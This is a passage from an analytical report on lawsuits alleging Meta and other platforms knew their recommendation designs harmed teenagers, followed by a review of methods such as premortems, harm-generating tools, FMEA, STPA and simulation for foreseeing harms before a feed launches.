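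Meta says it stopped the study because the method had failed. Participants in such a study know they have given up Facebook, and if they expect to feel better, they may report feeling better regardless of how Facebook affected them. Drug trials can address this problem with a placebo, but there is no equivalent for Facebook. LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) quotes Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, who said that the researchers had designed the study to overcome these expectation effects and first ran a pilot to test the design. He said the design didn't work, and the pilot showed only that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

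The objection is serious, but the result as Stone describes it has two possible explanations. People may have felt better because they expected to, or the people Facebook was making unhappy may have noticed that it was. Researchers could try to tell these apart by telling half the participants that a break usually helps and the other half that it usually makes no difference. If only the first half improved, expectation would be the more likely cause.

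Stone added that public studies of deactivation had found the same effect. That weakens the charge that Meta hid something the public didn't know, but it also suggests that publishing the pilot would have done the company little harm. When the allegations appeared in November 2025, the underlying documents were not public. Meta had asked the court to strike the documents, calling the plaintiffs' request to unseal them too broad.

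Even a flawless version of the study would have measured the effect of Facebook as a whole, including messages, notifications and news from friends, so it could not have shown that the recommendation system was responsible for any effect it found. It would also have provided little evidence about teenage girls unless enough of them took part.

### Hidden like counts

Meta suspected that Instagram's visible like counts harmed users, so it tested hiding them. Tomas Kabbabe, Instagram's senior director of data science, told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that this work, called "Project Daisy", began around 2018. The team hoped that people would post more freely and feel better about the app without visible counts. According to MLex (2026), Kabbabe testified that hiding them had little effect. He said some teenagers felt better, but most didn't feel much difference and disliked not being able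 to see what was popular. His account is consistent with the internal result, a 2 per cent fall in unfavourable social comparison and no measurable change in general well-being.

Instagram made hiding like counts an optional setting. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 Meta document, quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit, which shows how much the default mattered. Only 0.72 per cent of users turned the setting on themselves, while 35 per cent kept it on when it was the default.

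Suppose that 100,000 of a million teenagers regularly compare themselves unfavourably with others, and that the benefit of hiding like counts is the same for everyone. Hiding all like counts would spare about 2,000 of the 100,000 from these comparisons. If the counts were hidden by default, 35 per cent would keep the setting and about 700 would benefit. If hiding them were optional, about 14 would benefit. The last figure is probably too low, because the teenagers most bothered by like counts have the most reason to hide them.

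This is weak evidence that Meta accepted a serious harm, since the remedy it had tested did little, but it is stronger evidence of what Meta knew about optional settings. According to internal documents from 2022 quoted in the same lawsuit, young users rarely change their settings, and some found it "overwhelming" to try to change their notifications. A manager who made a safety feature optional after reading these findings would have known that hardly anyone would use it.

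### A default that Meta refused

George Volichenko worked on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023. The team wanted "take a break" reminders, which prompt people to stop after scrolling for a while, to be on by default for younger teenagers. He told a federal jury in Oakland, California, that the team did not get approval (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to measures of how long and how often people use the apps. He also testified that he was told the team existed mainly to protect the company in future lawsuits. He left soon afterwards.

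Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected to the focus on one feature out of many. Meta made the reminder a default for teenagers when it introduced separate teen accounts in 2024. That answers the charge that the company never acted, but it doesn't explain the earlier refusal.

Volichenko's testimony is the most direct evidence of acceptance in these cases because it concerns a particular decision and the reason for it. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show how much the missing default harmed anyone. It also comes from one former employee, who left because he felt the company did not share his values, and the case settled before the jury could weigh it.

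At the same trial, Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, called optional safety settings "designed to fail" and compared them to an air bag that drivers have to switch on for every journey (NPR, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). He testified that engineers had "very good ideas" for protecting young people from eating disorder content, but that these "got whittled down" in review (Fortune, 2026). He also said that Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 (Ortutay, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*, 2026). Béjar last worked for Meta in 2021, so he had inside knowledge of the earlier period but not of the teen accounts.

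The plaintiffs' lawyer showed jurors a passage stating that the company sometimes accepts a fine instead of complying with a rule, and sometimes complies "in the most minimal or literal way possible". Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said several times that he did not remember whether he had written it. The passage is about regulation in general, so it is weak evidence of whether anyone accepted a particular harm.

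### Who had read the research

Tennessee's trial, in a state court in Nashville, dealt more directly with whether research reached the people in charge. In his opening statement, the state's lawyer, Tom Cartmell, said that as early as 2017 Meta's product managers had described infinite scroll and notifications as bad for users and called for a public warning. He told jurors that Meta never gave one, according to The Next Web's *Tennessee tells jury Meta knew Instagram harmed teens and stayed silent*. These were allegations, although the jury could later compare them with the documents.

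Cartmell also questioned Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice-president of product, about a 2020 research presentation called "Teen Fundamentals". In it, children said they felt addicted to Instagram and couldn't stop even though they wanted to. Lyons did not know the presentation, but she knew that some teenagers reported using Instagram more than they wanted, in ways that harmed them. She said Meta had invested in time-management tools for this reason. From memory, she estimated that the share of teenagers whose use harmed their lives was in the low single digits of per cent. Two per cent of a million teenagers is 20,000 people, and a test of average effects could easily miss the harm to them.

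Lyons also testified that 67 per cent of teenagers log off within five minutes of a reminder that they have reached their daily limit. Judging the reminder's effect would require knowing how many would have logged off in those five minutes anyway and how many came back an hour later. The figure also excludes teenagers who never get a reminder.

Kabbabe, a Meta executive who works closely on the algorithm, said he had not reviewed much of the company's internal research on addiction and mental health. He did not think anyone could be addicted to Instagram, and said the company's tests showed that its work made people feel better. Meta knew about the problem in the sense that its researchers had reported it, but if Kabbabe's account is accurate, he could truthfully deny knowing the details.

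The parties also disputed whether the design caused the harm. MLex reported that Parker Huston, a psychologist who testified for Tennessee, conceded that there was not enough research to say that infinite scroll or push notifications individually lead to mental health harms. Huston added that this did not mean they cause none. Research in which teenagers say they cannot stop is good evidence of unwanted use, but weaker evidence that the use causes depression.

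### Whether safety pays

Meta's executives have answered the charge that the company put profit first by arguing that safety is good for business. Mosseri told a Los Angeles jury in February 2026 that it is "really hard to imagine" a case in which prioritising safety isn't good for revenue, Newsday reported. He said that Instagram earns less from teenagers than from any other age group, because they seldom click on advertisements and many have little to spend. The plaintiff's lawyer replied that people who join a platform young tend to stay longer, which makes them valuable later. Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* reported that Lyons likewise testified in Tennessee that protecting children protects the company's bottom line.

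Lyons said she thought teenagers accounted for about 2 per cent of revenue. If she meant the whole company's revenue, that would be about $4 billion of Meta's $201 billion in 2025. She also said it was a misconception that more time means more advertising money, because people who stay for half an hour see fewer advertisements per minute, and staler ones.

Her point about stale advertisements is plausible, but longer sessions could still earn more in total. Suppose the first ten minutes of a session bring in 20 cents and the next twenty minutes only 10 cents. Earnings per minute fall by three-quarters, but the longer session earns 30 cents instead of 20. Three separate ten-minute visits would earn 60 cents. On these invented figures, a company has little reason to lengthen sessions but a strong reason to bring people back often, for instance with notifications.

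Other evidence at the trials counts against the claim that safety always pays:

- A former Meta advertising executive testified that maximising users' time and signing up teenagers were vital for revenue, as Hughes (2026), in *For Meta, signing up teens was vital, former executive tells Tennessee court*, reported.
- Tennessee's lawyers produced an internal chat that suggested staff weighed protections for teenagers against publicity benefits and return on investment. Swift (2026), in *Meta executive, Tennessee expert offer different views of teen protection priorities*, reported that another executive, Miki Rothschild, had called teenagers' safety and privacy top priorities and cited "business sacrifices" as proof.

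Rothschild's testimony is hard to reconcile with Mosseri's, because if protecting teenagers requires sacrifices, it isn't always good for revenue. Both could be right if safety measures lower use in the short run but raise revenue over several years, as YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos first lowered and then raised watch time. In that case, Meta would have been wrong to judge the break reminder by short-term metrics, and refusing it would have been bad for the company as well as its users.

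### TikTok and YouTube

Most of the public evidence concerns Meta. The school districts' lawyers also accuse TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube of hiding risks they had recognised internally, but give less detail. Their most striking TikTok documents concern publicity. After TikTok sponsored the National PTA, an American parents' and teachers' organisation, TikTok officials allegedly wrote that the PTA would "do whatever we want going forward in the fall". If the quotation is fair, it shows that TikTok wanted the PTA's support on child safety, but not what the company knew about its feed.

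Google says the lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it describes as a streaming service that people mainly watch on television screens. This description does not settle whether recommendations keep some children watching longer than they want to. The thin record on these companies may mean that they knew less than Meta, studied less, or have so far disclosed fewer documents.

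### The selection problem

In American civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other through a process called discovery. The plaintiffs' lawyers pick out the passages that most help their case, and the public sees those first. Stone accuses the lawyers of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". According to Firstpost, a commentator on Project Mercury ended a thread by noting that everything in it relied on the plaintiffs' context, and Stone replied that this was the real story.

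A single alarming message from an employee is weak evidence that a feature did harm. Suppose that 500 employees write about a harmless feature over several years, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of writing something alarming about it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. If the feature were harmful, the chance would be only slightly higher, so lawyers searching the company's messages would almost certainly find an alarming one either way.

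Lawyers' selection of documents is much less likely to mislead readers when a document records that a manager rejected a proposed remedy because of its effect on metrics, since that record would not exist unless someone had made the decision. Complete studies are also better evidence than excerpts, because readers can check the method and see the results that the lawyers left out.

Companies select evidence too. Kabbabe told jurors about favourable tests, and Lyons chose which figures to present. Companies can also generally withhold their lawyers' advice as privileged. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that the federal judge raised concerns about how Meta was handling claims of privilege. The witnesses were not a random sample either, since those who testified for the states included people who had left Meta unhappy, and those who defended the company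 mostly still worked there.

Settlements then limited the testimony on record. Meta and the states agreed to end the case when Mosseri had only begun testifying and Zuckerberg was still due to testify in Oakland.

### Verdicts and settlements

The outcomes below concern different questions. The two largest sums in the table come from a settlement and a judge's order, not from a jury.

| Case | How it ended | Amount | Position in December 2026 |
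|---|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury finding of negligence, 25 March 2026 | $6 million: $4.2 million from Meta, $1.8 million from Google | On appeal |
| New Mexico against Meta, first phase | Jury finding that Meta misled consumers about safety, 24 March 2026 | $375 million | Meta has said that it will appeal |
| New Mexico against Meta, second phase | Judge's finding of a public nuisance, 6 August 2026 | $567 million, plus safety measures | Separate from the states' settlement |
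| States against Meta, including the Oakland trial | Settlement, 26 August 2026 | Up to $17.1 billion | Approved by the federal judge; Meta admitted no wrongdoing |

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case said that she had become addicted as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The figures in Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) imply that half of the $6 million is compensatory and half is punitive, and that Meta is responsible for 70 per cent of each half. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and both companies appealed in July. Meta says that nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app.

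A company can be negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care, without knowing about a harm. Punitive damages require more than negligence. AllMind's *Los Angeles jury reaches verdict in landmark social media addiction case* reports that the jury also found malice, which in California can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety. Of these findings, this one comes closest to a conclusion that the companies knew about a danger and accepted it. But it concerns one plaintiff, and the jurors, like those in the drawbridge experiment, already knew that something had gone wrong.

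New Mexico's jury decided whether Meta had misled the public. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the case centred on child predators on Instagram and Facebook, so much of it has little to do with recommendations. The later nuisance finding and payment, reported in The Star's *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026), bring the New Mexico total to $942 million. In a separate case, another New Mexico jury has since found that Meta wilfully lied 26 times about subjects including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*.

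*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta's settlement with the states guarantees about $12 billion. Meta owes roughly $5 billion more only if rival platforms accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), published totals range from $16.68 billion to Meta's own figure of $18 billion, which apparently includes a large award for Texas. Meta will pay over ten years. If it paid $17.1 billion in equal instalments, each year's payment would be about $1.7 billion, less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue.

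The settlement terms in California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. These users can also choose a feed that isn't personalised. The attorney general describes the rule on likes as a ban on showing counts to under-18s, while Bansal and Hendrix describe it as hiding them by default. The difference matters because 65 per cent of users in Meta's figures turned the counts back on when they could. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

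A settlement is poor evidence of guilt. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties in the Oakland case could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts considered unlikely, if not impossible. But even a 2 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $20 billion, so a company sure of its innocence might still pay $17 billion to avoid the risk.

The settlement also ended Tennessee's trial without a verdict, according to CVN's *State of Tennessee v. META Platforms Inc., et al* (2026). In the second Los Angeles test case, Meta settled during jury selection, and Snap, which owns Snapchat, followed on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Social media companies had earlier agreed to pay $27 million to settle a school district's case, according to Bloomberg's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026).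 The states' deal does not cover the thousands of remaining claims by individuals and school districts.

### Sorting the cases

The table applies the five categories to what the evidence supports so far. Some entries depend on testimony that no jury has accepted.

| Effect | Category | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| More time spent on Instagram | Intended, if the internal "milestones" were goals | Zuckerberg disputed that reading |
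| Some teenagers use Instagram more than they want, to their harm | Foreseen and accepted, at least in part, once executives knew | How many teenagers it harms, and whether Meta's tools were an adequate response |
| Fewer younger teenagers take breaks because the reminder is optional | Foreseen and accepted from the refusal until 2024 | Rests on Volichenko's testimony; size of the harm unknown |
| Heavy use contributes to mental health problems | Foreseeable but not considered, for executives who had not read the research | Whether the design is the cause |
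| Facebook users feel worse than they would without it | Foreseen and accepted if Project Mercury was sound | Meta says that the pilot failed |
| Publishers post more divisive material after Facebook's 2018 change | Recognised only afterwards, then accepted while Facebook kept the weights | How much the change contributed |

If Stone is right about Project Mercury, Meta did not know whether Facebook was making people feel worse. Stopping a bad study is reasonable, and a company has done nothing wrong if it then runs a better one. But if it suspects the answer to a question and stops researching it, it is acting like the manager who tells researchers not to study children's sleep.

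None of these effects falls in the last category, effects nobody could reasonably have foreseen. This is unsurprising, because lawyers look for cases in which somebody gave a warning. The documents therefore support the claim that Meta knew about and accepted some harms, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all harmful effects, at Meta or elsewhere, companies knew about and accepted.

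The word "accepted" also covers very different conduct. Meta tested hidden likes, gave parents controls and eventually made the break reminder a default, so it did not simply ignore what it learned. But under Michael Walzer's stricter version of double effect, someone who foresees a harm must try to reduce it even at some sacrifice to themselves. If Volichenko's account is right, Meta declined to make that sacrifice for the reminder when he was there, but did so a year or so later.

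## Foreseeing harmful effects before release

The warnings in Meta's internal documents mostly came from studies of features that people were already using. Fixing a problem at that stage means taking something away from users or giving up traffic the company relies on. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) quotes the technology scholar David Collingridge on this dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive. Several methods are meant to help teams foresee some of these problems earlier.

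To compare the methods on a single case, suppose a team runs a short-video feed for 13- to 17-year-olds. Its ranking function adds up predicted watch time and predicted likes. In six weeks, the team plans to launch a version that also adds predicted shares, where a share means sending a clip to a friend or a group chat. The team wants teenagers to find more clips they can enjoy together. It also expects them to open the app more often, because messages from friends will bring them back.

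### Structured imagination

Boyarskaya and colleagues suspect that many harms go unforeseen because of what the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called failures of imagination. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began asking authors to discuss how their work could do harm, and the researchers read these impact statements in 35 accepted papers. Some authors considered only harms connected with war or mass disaster, or assumed that only users could have bad intentions. Others treated adoption of their method as a benefit in itself. The better statements described particular failures and admitted uncertainty.

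The researchers suggest asking who might be affected, what the system lets people do, and when and how harm could follow. For the video feed, the people affected include pupils who appear in other people's clips and may not have an account. Users can share a clip in a private chat, where no moderator sees it, and a humiliating clip can reach everyone in a school year in one evening. By asking these questions, the team would notice the danger, but it couldn't estimate even roughly how many such cases to expect.

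Ready-made forms are quicker, but they direct attention to whatever their writers thought of. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom study in which teams of students each completed one of three prominent forms for an imaginary video chatbot. Students named some of the harms because the forms prompted them to, and only one form included a question about people under 18. A team building a feed for teenagers could complete either of the other two without answering a question about its users' age.

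*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) compares ordinary brainstorming with two structured exercises. In a Futures Wheel, the team writes the planned change in the middle of a board and asks what would happen next if it became common. The team writes the answers that everyone finds plausible in a ring around the change, then asks the same question about each answer, until there are three rings. The video team might predict more shared clips, which lead to more messages, which make phones buzz at night. In empathy mapping, the team picks one person it can relate to and one it can't, and writes down what each would see, hear, say, do, think and feel.

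Both exercises produced clearly better results than free-form brainstorming when teams considered a chatbot companion. However, the study had ten workshops, with 54 people in all, and each workshop tested a different combination of topic, exercise and AI assistance. With only one team per combination, an unusually good team could make its exercise look better than it is.

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised another exercise, the premortem, in Harvard Business Review (2007). The leader asks the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Everyone writes down possible reasons alone, and then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have no more. The team uses the list to improve its plan. Speaking up about problems is safer in this exercise because the leader has asked for them.

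In its premortem, the video team imagines that it is next June and the company has withdrawn the share term. An engineer writes that creators began telling viewers to "send this to someone who needs to lose weight". A designer writes that group chats kept pupils up until 2 a.m. The youngest member of the team, who left school four years ago, writes that pupils used the feed to find videos of fights at their own school. All three could be right, but the list includes only harms that someone in the room could imagine.

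The evidence for premortems is thin. Klein's article cites one experiment, from 1989, and states that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. But *The premortem*, a review of the research, reports that people in the experiment gave about 30 per cent more reasons, and the extra reasons weren't necessarily correct. The review also covers a 2010 experiment with 178 students, in which a premortem lowered confidence in a plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. That helps if the plan is bad, but a team might also lose confidence in a good plan.

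### Tools that generate possible harms

A team that runs out of ideas about possible harms can look at harms already reported elsewhere. Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) built BLIP, a website that uses a language model to find and summarise harms reported in technology magazines, and sorts them by the part of life they affect, such as health or politics. Nine computer scientists listed harms in their own field from memory, then searched online for more, and finally used BLIP.

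| Step | New harms per person | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| Online search | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| BLIP | 7.0 | 10.5 |

The fixed order put BLIP at a disadvantage because participants had already given the obvious answers. But copying harms from a catalogue is easier than thinking of them, and the researchers did not measure how serious the added harms were. BLIP appeared to help least with social media, whose harms are already familiar. The video team would quickly find reminders of bullying, body image and dangerous dares in BLIP, but probably little on the effects of a share term, since magazines cover apps far more often than ranking weights.

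Farsight, a tool from Google, works inside software for writing language model prompts. It shows news reports about related AI incidents and generates possible uses, people affected and harms, which the user can edit or delete. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested whether using the tool makes people better at thinking of harms unaided. They asked 42 people at Google to list the harms of an email summariser without help. Each person then did a second task with one of three aids, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

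After using Farsight, people listed an average of 2.4 more harms than before. The increase was 3.0 with a simpler version of the tool and close to zero with a written guide. Users of the full version were more likely to consider people who are indirectly affected and harms that lead to further harms. For the video feed, someone might think of the pupil in a clip as well as the pupil watching it.

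Seven raters then judged how likely and severe the harms were, without knowing which aid each person had used. The average ratings did not change significantly, and Wang and colleagues conclude that people found more harms of the same quality. But the raters barely agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. With ratings this noisy, the study could have missed a considerable change in quality.

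*AHA!* is more systematic. It draws up a grid with a row for each affected group and a column for each way the system might go wrong. For each cell, it writes the start of a short story, such as one in which the system wrongly rejects your job application. Crowd workers and GPT-3, an early language model, then complete the story by describing a harm. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) used it to collect 4,113 answers about five uses of AI, including hiring, loans and content moderation, and judged 93 per cent of them meaningful.

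In the content moderation case, crowd workers' answers covered about 14 kinds of harm for each affected group, GPT-3's covered about 13, and the combined set covered more than 18. The combined set had about twice as many answers, so it would probably have covered more kinds of harm even if all the answers had come from one source. But the crowd's answers and the model's tended to cover different types of harm, which is a better reason to use both.

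Most of the columns in this grid are errors, which is a problem for the video team. A viewer loses only a few seconds if the model wrongly predicts that they will share a clip, but the harm is serious if it correctly predicts that they will send a clip of a crying classmate to forty people. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that AHA! covers harms from faulty behaviour, although a system can also do harm when it works as intended. The video team would need to add a column for correct predictions.

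It would also need time to read the results. With ten rows, five columns and six answers in each cell, the grid produces 300 harms, which would take five hours to read at one a minute. Some of the nine responsible-AI professionals who tried AHA! worried that it replaces the problem of thinking up harms with that of reviewing them, although all nine found harms in its output that they would not have thought of themselves.

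To reduce the reading, *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) ranks 2,034 past incidents by their relevance to a new product. An incident's score depends on the features it shares with the product, such as industry and type of user, and on how similar the written descriptions are. A language model rated the resulting lists above those of a simpler method in 86 per cent of comparisons. But the ranking was trained on relevance ratings from another language model, GPT-4o, so this result mostly shows agreement between language models' ratings. After 21 people had tried the system, the researchers added 13 features to the comparison, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, which are both essential for assessing a feed aimed at teenagers.

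Workshop teams can also use language models to help foresee harms. In Govers and colleagues' study, teams with AI help produced 48 per cent more ideas about the chatbot companion, but most of the increase was in benefits and remedies. The number of risks rose only from 80 to 96, though raters considered them more plausible and more severe. For a system that allocates donated kidneys, AI help improved quality much less. People more often thought of societal and long-term risks, while the AI's risks were mostly about the model's capabilities. One participant said that under time pressure, colleagues became "less critical of what the tool said". The video team would therefore benefit from finishing its own list of risks before asking the AI for one.

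### Hazard analysis from engineering

Engineers who want to prevent accidents in aircraft or factories start from how the system is built. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part could fail and work out the effects, causes and remedies. In a common version, they also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to set priorities. The video team's table might include these invented rows.

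| Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log counts accidental taps as shares | The feed fills with clips nobody meant to send | 2 | 7 | 3 | 42 |
| A moderator's warning arrives an hour late | A violent clip has already reached group chats | 8 | 5 | 4 | 160 |
| The age check treats a 13-year-old as an adult | The child gets clips meant for adults | 8 | 4 | 6 | 192 |

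Multiplying the scores can produce a misleading ranking. A failure that could kill someone, with scores of 10, 1 and 4, gets 40 and ranks below the accidental taps. A more basic limitation is that every row needs a part that fails. If a humiliating clip spreads because teenagers want to share it, the table has no row for it, because the share model, the ranking function and the notifications all worked as designed.

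System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, such as injury to a teenager or lasting humiliation. It then draws a diagram of what controls what and what information flows back. Here, the team sets the weights of the ranking function, which selects the clips. The ranking function receives data on the teenager's taps, and the team sees the totals in charts.

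Next, the team considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. The table shows how they apply to moving a clip up the feed because of its predicted shares.

| Type of unsafe action | Example in the video feed |
|---|---|
| The system doesn't act when it should | A harmless clip of a school play gets no boost, and cruel clips take its place |
| It acts when it shouldn't | It moves up a clip of a crying pupil because classmates are likely to send it on |
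| It acts too early or too late, or in the wrong order | It moves up a dare before a moderator has checked it |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps promoting the dare for days after the first injury |

The team then asks why each of these effects might happen. The log records that a teenager sent a clip, but not whether they did so out of affection or contempt, so the model shows the clip to more people in either case. The team's charts show total shares, but the team hears nothing from the pupil in the clip. The team could therefore let anyone report a clip they appear in, with or without an account, and suspend the share bonus after each report until a moderator has looked.

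STPA would still miss any loss that the team didn't name at the start, such as lost sleep, and it doesn't estimate how often a loss will happen. There is little evidence about these methods from recommendation systems. In 2023, Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image system and found technical, social and ethical hazards, although neither method was designed to look for the social and ethical ones. A case study like this can show that engineers' methods produce relevant warnings, but not how many of the warnings would prove correct.

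### Asking the people affected

Teenagers know things about sharing that engineers can't learn from logs. The video team could recruit 24 of them, with their parents' consent, show them the clips that the new ranking would favour, and ask what they would do with each clip and what would happen at school the next day. They might explain that people often send a clip to mock it, or that everyone notices who never gets sent anything. The team would then revise the plan and show it to them again.

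Some teenagers will not want to discuss their own humiliation in front of others. The team can instead ask about a pupil in a short fictional scenario, called a vignette. *ECHO* (2025) describes a participatory method that combines vignettes with a grid of the people affected, on the grounds that people's positions determine which harms they are exposed to.

Whether the team learns of a rare harm depends heavily on whom it invites. If a harm affects 2 per cent of teenagers, a random group of 24 has only a 38 per cent chance of including one of them (1 − 0.98²⁴). The team would need a random group of about 150 to be 95 per cent sure. It would be cheaper to recruit people who have been bullied or have had an eating disorder, though the team can't use this group to estimate how common a problem will be.

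Consultations on recommendation systems have often involved professionals. Stray and colleagues describe one in which about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit network of companies, universities, media and civil society groups, rated a list of values for a type of recommendation system and then discussed it in small groups. The researchers revised their list and definitions in response. An exercise like this can clarify conflicts between values, such as free expression and safety, but the participants were not there as ordinary users of a feed, and none were young teenagers.

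Participants can also explore how recommendations would change if they were someone else. Ahn, Wolter and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Counterfactual Exploration of Algorithmic Harms in Recommender Systems*, built a dashboard from the film ratings of 5,180 people. A woman who asks what she would get if she were a man sees the recommendations of a real man with similar tastes. The dashboard also measures how far recommendations depart from a person's tastes:

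Mismatch = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is a category's share of what the person likes, q is its share of what the system recommends, and Σ means the sum over all categories. A perfect match would score zero. If a teenager likes football and music clips equally, and the new ranking would make the feed 80 per cent football, the mismatch is 0.22. Entropy, a separate measure of variety, falls from 0.69 to 0.50.

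Ahn and colleagues illustrate the dashboard with invented users, which shows how it works but not whether it helps people notice harms. Before building it, they interviewed eight people. None of the eight initially knew that recommendations could stereotype them, but they considered this serious once they heard about it. A team may therefore have to explain some harms before asking for opinions.

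The matched man may also differ from the woman in ways the data don't record, so gender isn't necessarily the cause of a difference in their recommendations. The video team can make a cleaner comparison by ranking the same clips for the same teenager with and without the share term. The team would see, for instance, that diet clips move up for some 13-year-olds. But this comparison would cover only the first new feed, before friends and creators had responded.

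### Simulation

To study those responses before launch, a team can simulate them, and simple arithmetic is sometimes enough. Suppose that each viewer of a humiliating clip passes it on to m new viewers on average. As long as m is less than 1, a single first viewer leads to a total audience of

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

If m is 0.8, the average audience is 5. If the share term raises m by a fifth, to 0.96, the audience grows to 25. But if m starts at 0.4, the same increase takes it to 0.48, and the audience grows only from 1.7 to 1.9. The new ranking could therefore multiply the clip's audience by five or hardly change it, depending on the initial value of m, which the team would have to measure.

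A fuller simulation would give each simulated teenager friends, tastes and a bedtime, then run the old and new rankings many times. The team could change one assumption at a time to find which ones affect the result most. This could reveal sudden jumps like the one above, or problems that build up over months. It would miss any behaviour that its rules can't produce, such as a new kind of dare.

Researchers who use language models no longer have to write all the simulated behaviour by hand. Buçinca and colleagues mention an early example, in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated conversations between invented members of an online community so that its designers could refine the rules. In 2025, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg let language-model users post, repost and follow each other on a very simple platform. The users formed partisan groups, a small elite gained most of the influence,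 and posts from polarised users spread further than others. The researchers then tried six remedies, including a chronological feed. These brought modest improvements at best and made some outcomes worse.

Alternative rankings reduced polarisation among real people in the six-month experiment around the 2024 election, although changing the ranking achieved little among these simulated users. The two studies measured different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the experiment is much better evidence of how people respond.

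Amy Winecoff and colleagues argued in 2021 that simulations of recommendation systems resemble experiments and should meet the same standards. They found that researchers model users in very different ways and often don't explain their models well enough. This makes the results hard to interpret, reproduce and apply beyond the simulation. The video team would need evidence that the simulation's assumptions fit real teenagers before acting on a simulated rise in bullying.

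Simulating users with language models makes these assumptions harder to inspect, because many of them come from the model's training. In a separate review, Larooij and Törnberg found that many studies checked their simulated people only by judging whether they seemed believable. A simulated 14-year-old could write a convincing message and still share clips at the wrong rate, which would ruin a prediction as sensitive as the one above. A better test would be to simulate a change from last year whose results the company already knows. If the simulation gets that change wrong, the company has little reason to trust its prediction about the new one.

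### From a list to a prediction

By now the video team has listed several hundred possible harms but has little idea which are likely, and it has a launch date to meet. The main objection to this work is that a longer list doesn't show which harms are likely or make anyone act on them. A company could file the list to satisfy a legal duty to assess risks without changing anything.

Much of the evidence supports this objection. Wang and colleagues' raters hardly agreed on which harms were likely or severe. One professional who tried AHA! wanted severity scores, while another asked whose values the scores would reflect. When six more researchers used BLIP on their own projects, three were neutral about using it again, and some felt that dealing with such harms was not their job. None of the studies of these tools followed a product after release to find out which of the listed harms occurred.

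A written prediction can address part of the problem. The Uncertainty Project's *Pre-Mortem* includes an optional step where the team assigns a probability to each possible cause of failure. The video team could do this for its most worrying harms, and add a date and a way of checking.

| Prediction for the first three months, if the team launches as planned | Probability | How to check |
|---|---|---|
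| The share of teenagers who say that someone passed round a clip mocking them rises from 3 per cent to at least 4 per cent | 40% | Survey, compared with towns that keep the old ranking |
| Sharing between midnight and 6 a.m. rises by at least 10 per cent | 70% | Activity logs from the same towns |
| One of the 100 most-shared clips tells viewers to send it to someone in order to insult them | 90% | Staff watch the 100 clips |

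Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the first event doesn't happen and the other two do, the scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, for an average of about 0.09. Lower is better, and always predicting 50 per cent scores 0.25. Three predictions could easily turn out well by luck, but after fifty launches the company would know whether events it considered 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. It could also compare the predictions that came from premortems, simulations and teenagers, and stop using the methods that do no better than guessing.

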